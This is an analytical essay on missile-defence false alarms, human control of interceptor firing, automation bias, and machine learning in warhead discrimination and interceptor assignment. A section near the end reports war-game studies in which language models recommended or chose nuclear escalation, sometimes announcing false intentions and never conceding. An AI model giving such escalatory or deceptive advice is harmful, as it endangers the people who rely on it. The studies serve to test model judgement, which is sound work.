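Three of the four alarms support them. NORAD's test software, its line-check messages and the Soviet satellites were all meant to make warning more dependable, and each produced a false alarm.

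Other researchers, known as the high-reliability school, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They concluded that organisations can run dangerous technology with very few accidents if leaders put safety first, provide backups, train people constantly and learn from errors. Brown took a similar view of the 1979 alarm in his memorandum to Carter. He thought it was reassuring overall because the separate data paths and the officers' judgement had stopped the error before it spread.

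Sagan found this too optimistic. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same alarms could have ended worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one, or if relations with Moscow had been tenser. He also thought that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting faults in the organisation. After the 1979 alarm, State Department adviser Marshall Shulman complained of a "complacency" about false alerts that disturbed him.

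The military's record of learning from false warnings is mixed. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, so it had apparently learned something from the previous November. But on 6 June, Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft in response to the same false messages as three days earlier. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a new $16 million facility that let programmers test software away from the live computers. NORAD also changed the format of its line-check messages and installed a display of what it was sending to other command posts, which it previously could not see. These repairs were sensible, but they mainly prevent faults that had already occurred.

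Whether a second sensor makes a warning system safer depends on how people connect it. If either of two independent sensors can start an alarm, and each produces 0.2 false alarms a year, the system produces 0.4. If an alarm requires both sensors, false alarms almost disappear, but two sensors that each detect 95 percent of attacks would both detect only about 90 percent of them. The Soviet satellites could start an alarm by themselves, so Perrow's warning applies to them. In 1979 and 1980, American officers used direct sensor data to check alarms that had started elsewhere, which is the kind of backup the high-reliability school has in mind.

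### What if a defence fires at a false alarm?

In 1979 officers needed up to a minute to notice the first contradictions and several more minutes to reject the alarm. A boost-phase defence would not have that long. The American Physical Society calculated that, against a solid-fuel missile, such a system would fire 45 seconds after launch, or 75 seconds if people took 30 seconds to decide. If it fired at 45 seconds, it could have done so before anyone in 1979 had noticed that something was wrong.

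The four alarms would have affected a defence that fired automatically in different ways.

| Alarm | What the computers received | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | A complete simulated attack | Interceptors fired at missiles that did not exist, if the test data reached the firing software |
| 1980 | False totals, with no missile positions | None, because the software had nothing to aim at |
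| 1983 | Apparent launches from real missile bases | Soviet interceptors in orbit, if there had been any, fired towards Montana |
| 1995 | A real rocket resembling a Trident | A research rocket destroyed |

Firing at nothing uses up interceptors, and ten false tracks could take almost all of the 44 that protect the United States against ICBMs.

The reaction of another nuclear power is a bigger danger. Satellites that detect ICBMs by their heat could also detect the large rockets that carry ground-based interceptors. Russian officers might see dozens of launches from American soil when, as far as they knew, nobody was attacking the United States. In 1995, their radars could show little about the Norwegian rocket beyond its height and speed. Interceptors fired from orbit could be even worse, because they would descend towards the country wrongly identified as the attacker.

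Journalists raised a milder version of this problem in 1980, when they asked whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might respond with their own and begin a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, a US defence official could not assure them that it would not happen. The United States could try to explain a mistaken launch of interceptors, but Russian officers might not believe the explanation. Forden and colleagues raised the same doubt about a plan to share US satellite data with Moscow, since a country launching a surprise attack would have a strong reason to send false data.

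### Can a defence make it easier to wait?

Supporters of missile defence argue that it would relieve the pressure to launch on warning. That pressure comes from the fear that an attack will destroy the missiles or the people who can order their launch. Gates wrote that a US president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, about as long as officers took to reject the 1979 alarm. Blair thought that older safeguards, such as confirming an attack before responding, weakened in the late 1970s when launching under attack became an established part of US war plans.

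If a defence could protect enough missiles and commanders, the president could wait for the first explosion. In a false alarm no explosion would come, so waiting would reveal the error without doing harm. This is a strong argument for a defence that covers missile silos and command posts.

The benefit depends on how many missiles appear to be coming. A leader with a few dozen dependable interceptors could have waited out the alarms over Petrov's five missiles or the single rocket of 1995 without much pressure to retaliate. The same interceptors would have offered little reassurance in 1979 or 1980, when screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. Alarms of that size are the most likely to frighten a leader into launching early.

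A country without a missile defence can also wait before responding to a warning. Missiles on submarines at sea would survive an attack on land, and if the sceptics about Petrov's role are right, Soviet leaders already planned to absorb the first explosions before they replied. Unlike a large defence, waiting this way doesn't weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, so it gives them no new reason to launch early.

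## Does a human in the loop make the decision safer?

Officers rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they had several minutes to compare the warnings with other evidence. People who approve interceptor launches may have much less time, or none, depending on the phase of the missile's flight in which the interceptor has to reach it.

### How many seconds are left for a person?

The American Physical Society (APS) study that estimated how many orbiting interceptors the United States would need also gives a timeline for interceptors fired from ships or aircraft near North Korea. Sensors have to detect the launch and then track the missile until software can predict roughly where it is going. The missile becomes fast enough to reach the continental United States 25 to 30 seconds before its engines stop, and the interceptor must arrive before then.

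In *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025), APS subtracts the tracking time from this deadline. That leaves 195 seconds for any human decision and the interceptor's flight if the missile is a liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, and 100 seconds if it is a solid-fuel Hwasong-18. APS says safe bases are typically at least 500 kilometres from the point of interception. An interceptor that accelerates steadily for 50 seconds to 5 kilometres a second needs about 125 seconds to fly that far, if we ignore gravity.

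| | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s after launch | 30 s after launch |
| Software can aim an interceptor | 65 s after launch | 45 s after launch |
| Interceptor must arrive | 260 s after launch | 145 s after launch |
| Interceptor's flight over 500 km | 125 s | 125 s |
| Left for a person | 70 s | None (25 s too few) |

Against the solid-fuel missile, this defence fails even if the software fires instantly, so removing the person would not help. Against the liquid-fuel missile, 70 seconds is a best case. If the missile is heading for Boston, interceptors fired without delay could reach it only from a strip of sea off North Korea's east coast. That strip almost disappears if North Korea's defences reach 200 kilometres out to sea.

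An earlier APS study, published in 2003, was more pessimistic. Frederick Lamb, a physicist who worked on both studies, told APS at the time that even the most optimistic scenarios left "no time for human decisions". The Hwasong-15 burns almost 50 seconds (about 20 percent) longer than the liquid-fuel missiles in that study, which accounts for most of the 70 seconds.

A government with interceptors in orbit can give itself more time to decide by putting more of them there. By the APS estimates, allowing 30 seconds for a decision against ten Hwasong-18s takes about 670 extra interceptors for every second. APS intends the 30 seconds for checking whether the launch is an ICBM, another kind of missile or a deception, and whether the defence itself is working properly. Software would do some of that checking, so a person would have less than the full 30 seconds.

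In midcourse, people have minutes to decide. Suppose the warheads coast for 25 minutes, sensors take 8 minutes to track and sort the objects, and an interceptor needs 10 to reach them. That leaves seven minutes, about as long as officers took to reject the 1979 alarm. But if ten missiles each released one convincing decoy, an officer who judged the objects one at a time would have 21 seconds for each. Using all seven minutes would also leave no time to check the result and fire again. People in midcourse can therefore approve a plan for the whole battle but not examine every shot. The terminal phase may last only 40 seconds, so they have to give approval before the warheads re-enter the atmosphere.

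### What can a person add?

A person may know something that the software cannot take into account. Officers doubted the 1960 false alarm at Thule partly because they knew that Khrushchev was in New York. Petrov had helped to refine the Soviet warning system, so he knew how unreliable it was.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he calls software "brittle" when it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. For example, a program with rules only for aircraft and missiles may classify radar interference as a missile, but an operator can suspect that nothing is there.

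People also want a human in the loop so that someone can answer for a mistaken shot. An officer who expects to explain a decision has a reason to take care, and an inquiry can ask what the officer knew. This argument works only if the officer really controlled the outcome. After Patriot shot down a US Navy jet in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair. Interference had created a false missile track, the crew had acted as trained, and Hawley doubted that they knew they had fired at an aircraft.

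### The argument for removing people

In SpaceNews' *Pentagon's Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025), Patrick Biltgen, who runs work on AI for space at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, said that "the human is the weak point in the loop." He thought "full auto mode" might be necessary in some situations, if the system had been properly verified and validated.

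Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argued that a defence against massed missiles or hypersonic salvos needs command systems that make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

Biltgen's colleague Dan Wald would keep people on the loop. He told a symposium that software could recommend intercepts while "two men in a can" supervised, instead of the dozen people involved now. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) also quotes an unnamed participant at a Pentagon briefing for companies, who said the defence might face hundreds of Russian or Chinese missiles instead of a handful from North Korea or Iran. Software could sort through that many much faster than people.

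Booz Allen sells AI services to the Pentagon, so its executives have a commercial reason to favour automation. But Hawley, who is sceptical of automation, also thinks it is necessary for defending against large missile attacks. Operators who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed, as could supervisors who trusted the software too little to let it work.

Tight human control can prevent a missile defence system from responding in time. After the second accident in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to obtain permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. The restriction did no harm because Patriot units had no more ballistic missiles to engage in that campaign.

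The argument from speed is therefore sound for the boost phase and for very large attacks, but it does not justify removing people who have several minutes to think. Biltgen's condition is also hard to meet, because nobody has yet found a way to validate such a system against a realistic nuclear attack.

### What happened to Patriot crews

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the firing logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, the system that guarded missile silos in North Dakota. Safeguard's operators gave permission to begin, and its computers then controlled most of the battle. This arrangement suited a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile, but Patriot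 works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft.

In early studies, Hawley and others found signs that automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use it. In 1991, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scuds, and the Army was proud of the results. It then gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. In 1992 Hawley set out the dangers in an unpublished paper but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

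After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who joined the Army Research Laboratory's investigation, thinks nobody can do this reliably. An operator who watches a system work correctly for months checks it less often. The operator also gets less practice doing the work by hand, so they react more slowly when something goes wrong. Automation can increase the need for training because supervisors have to understand how the software produces its output as well as how to do the task themselves.

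The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks before firing, and taught crews to question how the system had classified a target. But according to Hawley, training in 2017 was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other posts before they became expert. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

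Hawley's is an experienced practitioner's account, with no error rates and no comparison group of better-trained crews. He accepts that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of mistakes people will make but very poor at predicting when or how often. His 1992 paper still counts in his favour, because in it he identified the danger 11 years before the accidents. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

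### An experiment on 9,000 people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds, and in each they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly or entirely obscured aircraft.

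In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the instructions described as extensively tested or as still in testing. Whether the advice was correct varied at random.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that, when given AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those who knew most. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score.

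Participants followed the human adviser more often than the AI when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing, but they followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in testing.

Changing an answer could be the right choice, because the advice was sometimes correct. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 when practising, and guessing would have given them 2.5, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement. The share of changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one is therefore a better measure than the number of changes. Among people who had done badly when practising, this share was about half for those who knew least about AI, no better than if they had switched blindly, and nearly 70 percent for those who knew most.

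The participants were members of the public who took one short test with no lives at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because fairly junior personnel would do such a task in a real force. But a trained crew would know its equipment and might have been bored for hours, so the percentages can't serve as error rates for Patriot or Golden Dome. The curve does fit Hawley's account, since soldiers with only basic training may know just enough about a system to trust it too much.

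### When does approval amount to control?

US rules have long required air and missile defences to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody has clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the controls. He regards a system with a badly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

A person who approves a shot has effective control only if they can realistically refuse it. That depends on time, independent information, training, authority to refuse, and a safe default.

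The person needs enough time to check the recommendation, not just to approve it. Someone with 30 seconds to decide during a missile's boost phase could probably do little more than agree.

People may be able to make the decision earlier or later. Leaders could authorise automatic firing in advance, but only during an alert and only at launches from certain areas, much as Safeguard's operators would have given permission at the start. The software could also fire first and let a person cancel the shot. Patriot operators can already abort an interceptor in flight, and a similar feature in a boost-phase interceptor would give someone up to two minutes to do so. Other countries might still detect a cancelled launch, though, and parts of the interceptor could fall on China or Russia.

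*Independent information* matters because a person who sees only the software's conclusion has nothing to check it against. If officers who examine other evidence reject 90 out of 100 mistaken recommendations, the same officers would reject only 18 if they accepted four in five without examining that evidence. A second officer who relies on the same screen may hardly improve this figure.

Training should include difficult cases in which the software is wrong. Before 2003, Patriot crews mostly practised set drills, which Hawley thinks made them as brittle as the software. Designers can also make supervision harder. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes how the Navy first blamed the crew of the destroyer USS John McCain for a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Pentagon usually leaves crew tests of new systems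 until the design is nearly finished and changing it costs too much, so Hawley wants crews to try the systems early.

Officers also need the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. If commanders punish officers for letting a missile through but excuse mistaken shots, or treat questions as disloyalty, officers have little reason to object.

A *safe default* is what the system does if nobody responds. Patriot holds its fire by default in semi-automatic mode and fires by default in automatic mode. Which is safer depends on whether a mistaken shot or a missed missile would do more harm.

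### Mistaken shots and missed missiles

Let P be the chance that an attack is real, F the cost of firing by mistake, and M the cost of failing to fire at a real attack. Firing has the lower expected cost when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, or

P > F / (F + M).

If a mistaken shot only wastes an interceptor, we might set F at 1 and M at 100, and firing is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above about 1 percent. For a nuclear launch on warning, F is the harm from starting a nuclear war. M is the harm from waiting, which may include losing land-based missiles, although submarines could still retaliate. With F at 10,000 and M at 100, a leader should not launch unless the probability of an attack is above 99 percent.

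The same warning can therefore justify one action and not the other. In the earlier example of a crisis, one alarm meant a 33 percent chance of attack, and if a second, independent sensor confirmed it, the chance rose to 98 percent. Given these consequences of a wrong decision, the first alarm alone would justify firing an interceptor, but even a confirmed alarm would not justify a nuclear launch.

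Human approval also causes errors, because a careful officer will occasionally reject a real attack. The table covers a hypothetical crisis with 100 alarms, 33 of them real. The careful officer rejects 90 percent of the false alarms and 5 percent of the real ones. The deferential officer accepts 80 percent of all alarms without checking and treats the rest as the careful officer would.

| Who decides | False alarms acted on | Real attacks rejected | Cost for interceptors | Cost for nuclear launches |
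|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 67 | 0 | 67 | 670,000 |
| Careful officer | 6.7 | 1.65 | 172 | 67,000 |
| Deferential officer | 55 | 0.33 | 88 | 549,000 |

For interceptors, the software performs best alone, because the careful officer prevents about 60 wasted shots but lets more than one real attack through. For nuclear launches, the careful officer reduces the loss by 90 percent, while the deferential officer reduces it by only 18 percent. Even the careful officer would start nuclear wars by mistake, which is a reason not to launch on warning at all.

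The result for interceptors changes in calm times, when only one alarm in 200 is real. The careful officer would then prevent almost 900 mistaken shots in every 1,000 alarms and reject a real attack, on average, once in every 4,000 alarms. On these numbers, a defence should require human approval in calm times and fire automatically during an attack.

The better choice also changes if a mistaken shot could do serious harm. In the crisis example, the careful officer becomes the better choice once a mistaken shot does more than about 3 percent as much harm as a missed missile. A mistaken shot from a Patriot battery or warship with airliners overhead would easily exceed that threshold. A midcourse interceptor aimed at an object in space usually endangers nobody nearby, although another country might misinterpret its launch.

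Boost-phase defence is the hardest case because it leaves a person the least time to decide, and its mistakes could be much worse than a wasted interceptor. APS calculates that to stop missiles launched from many parts of North Korea, the United States would have to intercept them over China, hundreds of kilometres inside the border. A mistaken launch could send several interceptors there, perhaps dozens. APS concludes that such a defence must identify a threatening launch with very high confidence, and it would have less than a minute to do so.

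*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two ways that firing an interceptor could worsen a crisis. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, as when faulty software fires. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately without realising that it has crossed another state's red line. A person who approves each shot might prevent the software's mistake but still approve firing at a real missile over China without foreseeing how Beijing would react.

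They do not oppose all automation in nuclear forces. Software can process warning data and pass on orders faster and more reliably than people, which could leave leaders with more time to think. They worry more about systems that officers don't understand and might defer to in a crisis.

They also expect the states that most fear losing their ability to retaliate to accept the greatest risks. The formula gives the same result. For a country without submarines or other forces that could survive a first strike, waiting might do as much harm as launching by mistake. With F and M both at 10,000, the threshold for launching falls from 99 percent to 50 percent. An opponent's missile defence could add to a country's fear that it would be unable to retaliate.

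## What does machine learning change?

Parnas devoted one of his eight essays to artificial intelligence, which SDI's planners were considering for battle management. He distinguished two meanings of the term, the broader being any use of computers on problems that only people could solve before. Parnas admired some of this work but thought it was ordinary engineering, specific to each problem. In the narrower sense, programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb, write them into a program, and add another rule whenever they find a case the program handles wrongly.

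Parnas called the second approach, which used rules collected from experts, dangerous. He said the rules turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that after years of additions by trial and error, "one never knows when the program will fail." Identifying decoys was a further problem because there were no experts to copy. Parnas doubted that anyone could watch objects in flight and reliably pick out the warheads.

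Most AI systems today learn from data instead. A computer adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. The most common kind of program, a neural network, is a long chain of simple calculations containing thousands to billions of these numbers. The examples take the place of the expert. Developers can estimate the error rate by testing the network on examples held back from training.

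Parnas's other complaint still holds. Training is trial and error on an enormous scale, and nobody can predict from the resulting numbers which new object the network will misjudge. The measured error rate also applies only to objects like those in the training examples. SDI's successors have no examples of decoys that an enemy has kept secret, just as SDI had no experts on decoys.

### Sorting warheads from decoys

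Better discrimination would mean fewer shots wasted on decoys and fewer warheads that the defence doesn't shoot at, which Weiner and Rocklin call leakage in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*. In the earlier example of 10 warheads among 90 decoys, a defence with 72 interceptors and a strict threshold stopped a given warhead 88 percent of the time. If a learned classifier recognised 99 percent of the warheads, up from 90 percent, without mistaking more decoys for warheads, the same defence would stop a given warhead 96 percent of the time. Without that improvement, reaching 96 percent took 144 interceptors.

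The United States already uses machine learning to classify objects in missile defence. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* describes software for early warning radars that includes 37 algorithms, some of which involve machine learning. The agency has fielded version 1.0 and wants version 1.1 to have a database it can update for new threats without going back to the developer. The article gives no figures for the software's accuracy.

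Realistic training data are scarce. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019), no intercept test of the US midcourse system in those years included realistic decoys. Researchers therefore use simulated data. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* uses simulated radar echoes from three metal shapes: a cone, a cylinder, and a cone joined to a cylinder. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024), a study of radar images of military vehicles, uses computer models from the internet. The researchers accepted that these might differ from the real vehicles, and there is much less information available for modelling a secret warhead.

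A classifier can score well on simulated data and still do badly in use. *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition by Means of Singular Value Decomposition* explains that when the training and test data come from the same kind of source, both are usually clean and similar, so the results look good. In battle, a distant target gives a noisier signal and may appear at an angle missing from the database. *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems* reports a fairer test, in which researchers trained networks on synthetic images of vehicles and tested them on real ones. To do the same for enemy decoys, the defence would need recordings of those decoys in flight.

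*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train a classifier and the data it receives in use. Suppose the enemy brings new decoys that the improved classifier always classifies as warheads. The defence then faces about 100 apparent warheads with 72 interceptors, and its chance of stopping a real one falls from 96 percent to 43 percent. If the enemy instead disguises the warheads so that the classifier identifies only one in five, the defence stops less than 20 percent of them.

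Distribution shift is usually accidental, as when a vision system trained on summer images has to work in snow, but an enemy can cause it deliberately and keep trying disguises until one seems likely to work. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010), a report by scientists who advise the US government, called discrimination a stringent challenge. In a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the report judged that an attacker with reasonable time, money and skill can in principle field countermeasures that the defence cannot handle at a reasonable cost.

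Machine learning also can't recover information that the sensors never collected. If a warhead and a decoy produce the same measurements, no classifier can use those measurements to tell them apart. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) notes that, to save money, the United States built its discrimination radar in Alaska to use a lower frequency band than experts usually recommend. A radar using the higher band could have measured detail along the line of sight about three times more finely.

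### Why a confident answer can be wrong

Forecast International's *The AI Challenge*, an article by two defence market analysts, says that an AI model for identifying launches would need to rate its confidence, for example as a percentage. Many classifiers produce such a rating, but it can be highest for the objects least like those in the classifier's training data.

Suppose a classifier considers only how far an object wobbles, w, in degrees. It calculates a score

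s = 2 × (4 − w)

and converts this into a probability that the object is a warhead:

1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose a classifier uses an object's wobble to estimate the probability that it is a warhead. The warheads in its training data wobbled by about 2 degrees and the decoys by about 6 degrees, so it gives a typical warhead 98 percent and a typical decoy 2 percent. It would give a new decoy that wobbles by only half a degree 99.9 percent, more than a typical warhead, because the score rises as the wobble falls further below the 4-degree boundary, whether or not the training data included anything similar. Engineers can add a check for unfamiliar objects, but a decoy that wobbled by 2 degrees, like the warheads in the training data, would pass it.

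The percentage a classifier displays can mislead even when its training data included every type of object in the attack. Suppose half the objects in the training data are warheads, and the classifier recognises 90 percent of warheads but mistakes 10 percent of decoys for warheads. Then 90 percent of the objects it labels as warheads really are warheads. If each warhead in the attack comes with nine decoys, that figure falls to 50 percent. Operators could correct the percentage if they knew the ratio of decoys to warheads, but the enemy chooses that ratio. An officer who sees "90 percent" on a screen and is prone to automation bias will probably not make the correction.

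The two analysts also doubt that enough real data exist to train a model for the boost phase, and they consider synthetic data risky. The shortage is probably less severe for the boost phase than for midcourse, because infrared satellites have observed real rocket launches for decades. The analysts recommend using AI as one set of modules in a larger system that does not depend on AI output alone.

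### Learning to assign interceptors

Machine learning is better suited to assigning interceptors than to discrimination, because a simulator can produce as many practice battles as developers want and the aim of minimising damage is easy to express as a number. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions in simulation and gradually favours those that lead to better results.

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulates an attack by 50 drones on three zones of different value. Four weapons defend the zones, and each needs time to turn towards a target and to recharge. A small neural network receives noisy data about the drones and repeatedly chooses a target for each weapon. After 80 million training steps, the network's choices led to about 22 percent less damage than a hand-written set of rules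 did over 500 simulated attacks.

The result shows that learning can beat simple rules when targets and weapons interact in complicated ways. Palmas compared the network only with hand-written rules, so it remains unclear whether learning beats the best conventional methods. The battlefield is also only 200 metres across, and the drones follow routes fixed in advance, so they can't exploit patterns in the network's decisions as a human attacker might.

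For some versions of the interceptor assignment problem, the best strategy is already known, so machine learning cannot improve on it. Hong (2026) proves in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that spreading interceptors as evenly as possible is the best strategy when all the interceptors are identical, all the threats are identical and the defence fires a single salvo. With 20 interceptors, ten warheads and a kill probability of 0.6, an even spread lets 1.6 warheads through on average, while random assignment lets through 2.9.

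*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) considers a shoot-look-shoot defence, which reassigns its interceptors after each round. The paper proposes an allocation rule that is not learned and has mathematical performance guarantees. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) explores having a language model make the assignments, partly because conventional methods usually choose targets first and flight paths afterwards, and so may miss better combinations.

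A poor assignment is also much easier to catch than a poor classification. Once a network has proposed a plan, ordinary software can, in a fraction of a second, calculate its expected loss from the formula for the weapon-target assignment problem, compare that with the expected loss under a conventional plan, and choose the plan with the lower loss. The comparison depends on the kill probabilities and on which objects the system has classified as warheads, so it can't correct errors in either.

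### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, could summarise warnings for officers or suggest responses. Researchers have tested the models' judgement mainly by having them play national leaders or recommend what a state should do.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4, run invented countries in war games. According to a summary of the results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

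In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) pitted three newer models against one another in 21 games. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in one of seven kinds of crisis, such as a test of an alliance or a threat to the regime's survival. On every turn, both leaders simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be false.

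| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the games each model played. They are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so the last column represents zero, one and two cases. Claude had no all-out war in 14 appearances, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 19 percent. Both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents, which the simulation sometimes created by replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen a large nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other.

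GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Payne accepts that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects. A missile attack always imposes a deadline, so tests without time pressure may reveal little about how an adviser would behave during an attack. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

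The high rates may partly reflect models escalating because they were playing the roles they were given. The instructions described one country's leadership as tolerant of risk, and some scenarios presented the crisis as a last opportunity. A model summarising radar reports would have no such role.

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler format. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, written by specialists, in which a real state had to make a decision, and asked each model to recommend a course of action. They varied the state and the wording and ran every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, at 1.9 percent, but it also had the highest rate of recommending no escalation, at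 58 percent.

These figures are closer to Payne's than they look, because his are per game and these are per answer. A model with a 10 percent chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn would do so at least once in 88 percent of 20-turn games.

Consistency was a bigger problem. All five answers were the same for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and at least four were the same for 67 percent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when told that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response.

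The main objection to both studies is that officers would not use a language model this way. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce real use. We can't infer from either study how often a model would give dangerous advice at a command post, where people would ask different questions and could ignore the answers. The inconsistency matters more, because an officer who asks once can't know whether asking again would have produced different advice.

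A model that only summarises could also do harm. In 1979 officers rejected the false alarm because the sensors had detected nothing. A summary that described the 200 missiles on the display but left out the lack of sensor detections would have removed their best evidence that the alarm was false.

### What can be proved about a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function, so people can prove things about it, much as they can about other programs. For example, if the wobble classifier's sensor is off by at most half a degree, an object measured at 2 degrees really wobbles by between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees. Without the sensor error, its score, s, would be between 3 and 5, so the classifier would still call it a warhead, with at least 95 percent confidence. When small changes in the input don't change the answer, the classifier has *local robustness*. The same reasoning proves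 that the classifier will keep mistaking the steady decoy for a warhead.

Proofs become difficult as networks grow. A typical unit in a network adds up its inputs, passes on the total if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero. A network of 300 units has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive units, and each combination can give the network a different formula. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford built a tool called Reluplex that could rule out many combinations at once. They used it on networks with five inputs and 300 units, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. For most of these networks, they proved that the software would never report that the way was clear when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within a given range of distances and speeds. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so it is hard in the same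 way as the weapon-target assignment problem.

Later tools can check some image classifiers with millions of adjustable numbers, but mostly they check only whether small changes to particular images would change the classifier's answer. A statistical method called randomised smoothing works on still larger networks. In 2019 it could guarantee, with high probability, that a classifier's answer was correct and stable for 49 percent of the images in a standard test, but only against very small changes. An enemy's decoy can differ from the training examples by far more than that.

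To prove that a neural network recognises every warhead, engineers would need an exact description of what counts as a warhead in sensor data, just as they would need a specification for any other program. If they had that description, they could program it directly and would not need the network. Proving that a language model gives good advice is even harder, because such models have billions of adjustable numbers and nobody has a precise specification of good advice.

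Proofs about the ordinary code around a network are more practical. Palmas tried one version of his system with *action masking*, which removes forbidden choices before the network selects a target. In a missile defence, similar code could remove every target the system is not authorised to engage. A proof that this code works would hold regardless of what the network had learned.

### What Golden Dome's officials say AI will do

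When Golden Dome's managers discuss AI, they mostly describe plans. Pentagon slides at an industry day in August 2025 mentioned an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain what it would do, according to Defense One. In February 2026 Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said AI would sort large amounts of data, quickly present options to decision-makers, and power the command network (Breaking Defense, *To overcome Golden Dome 'affordability' hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*).

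| Function | Public status |
|---|---|
| Classifying objects in early warning radar data | Version 1.0 fielded; machine learning forms part of it |
| Presenting options to commanders | Planned |
| Coordinating sensors and interceptors through an AI-powered command network | Planned; contractors are developing command software |
| AI-enabled fire control | Named as a concept, without details |
| Speeding up the analysis of test data | Suggested by a participant at the industry day |

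On 14 September 2026 Guetlein said that the command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerated (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). His plan resembles the policy that the cost calculation favoured, which used human approval in calm times and automatic firing during an attack.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme, but they ask who decides that the threat has accelerated and what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the change. A false alarm could also trigger it. The 1979 test data would have looked like a very rapid acceleration, so a system that responded to the display could have reduced human control just when officers needed to check the data.

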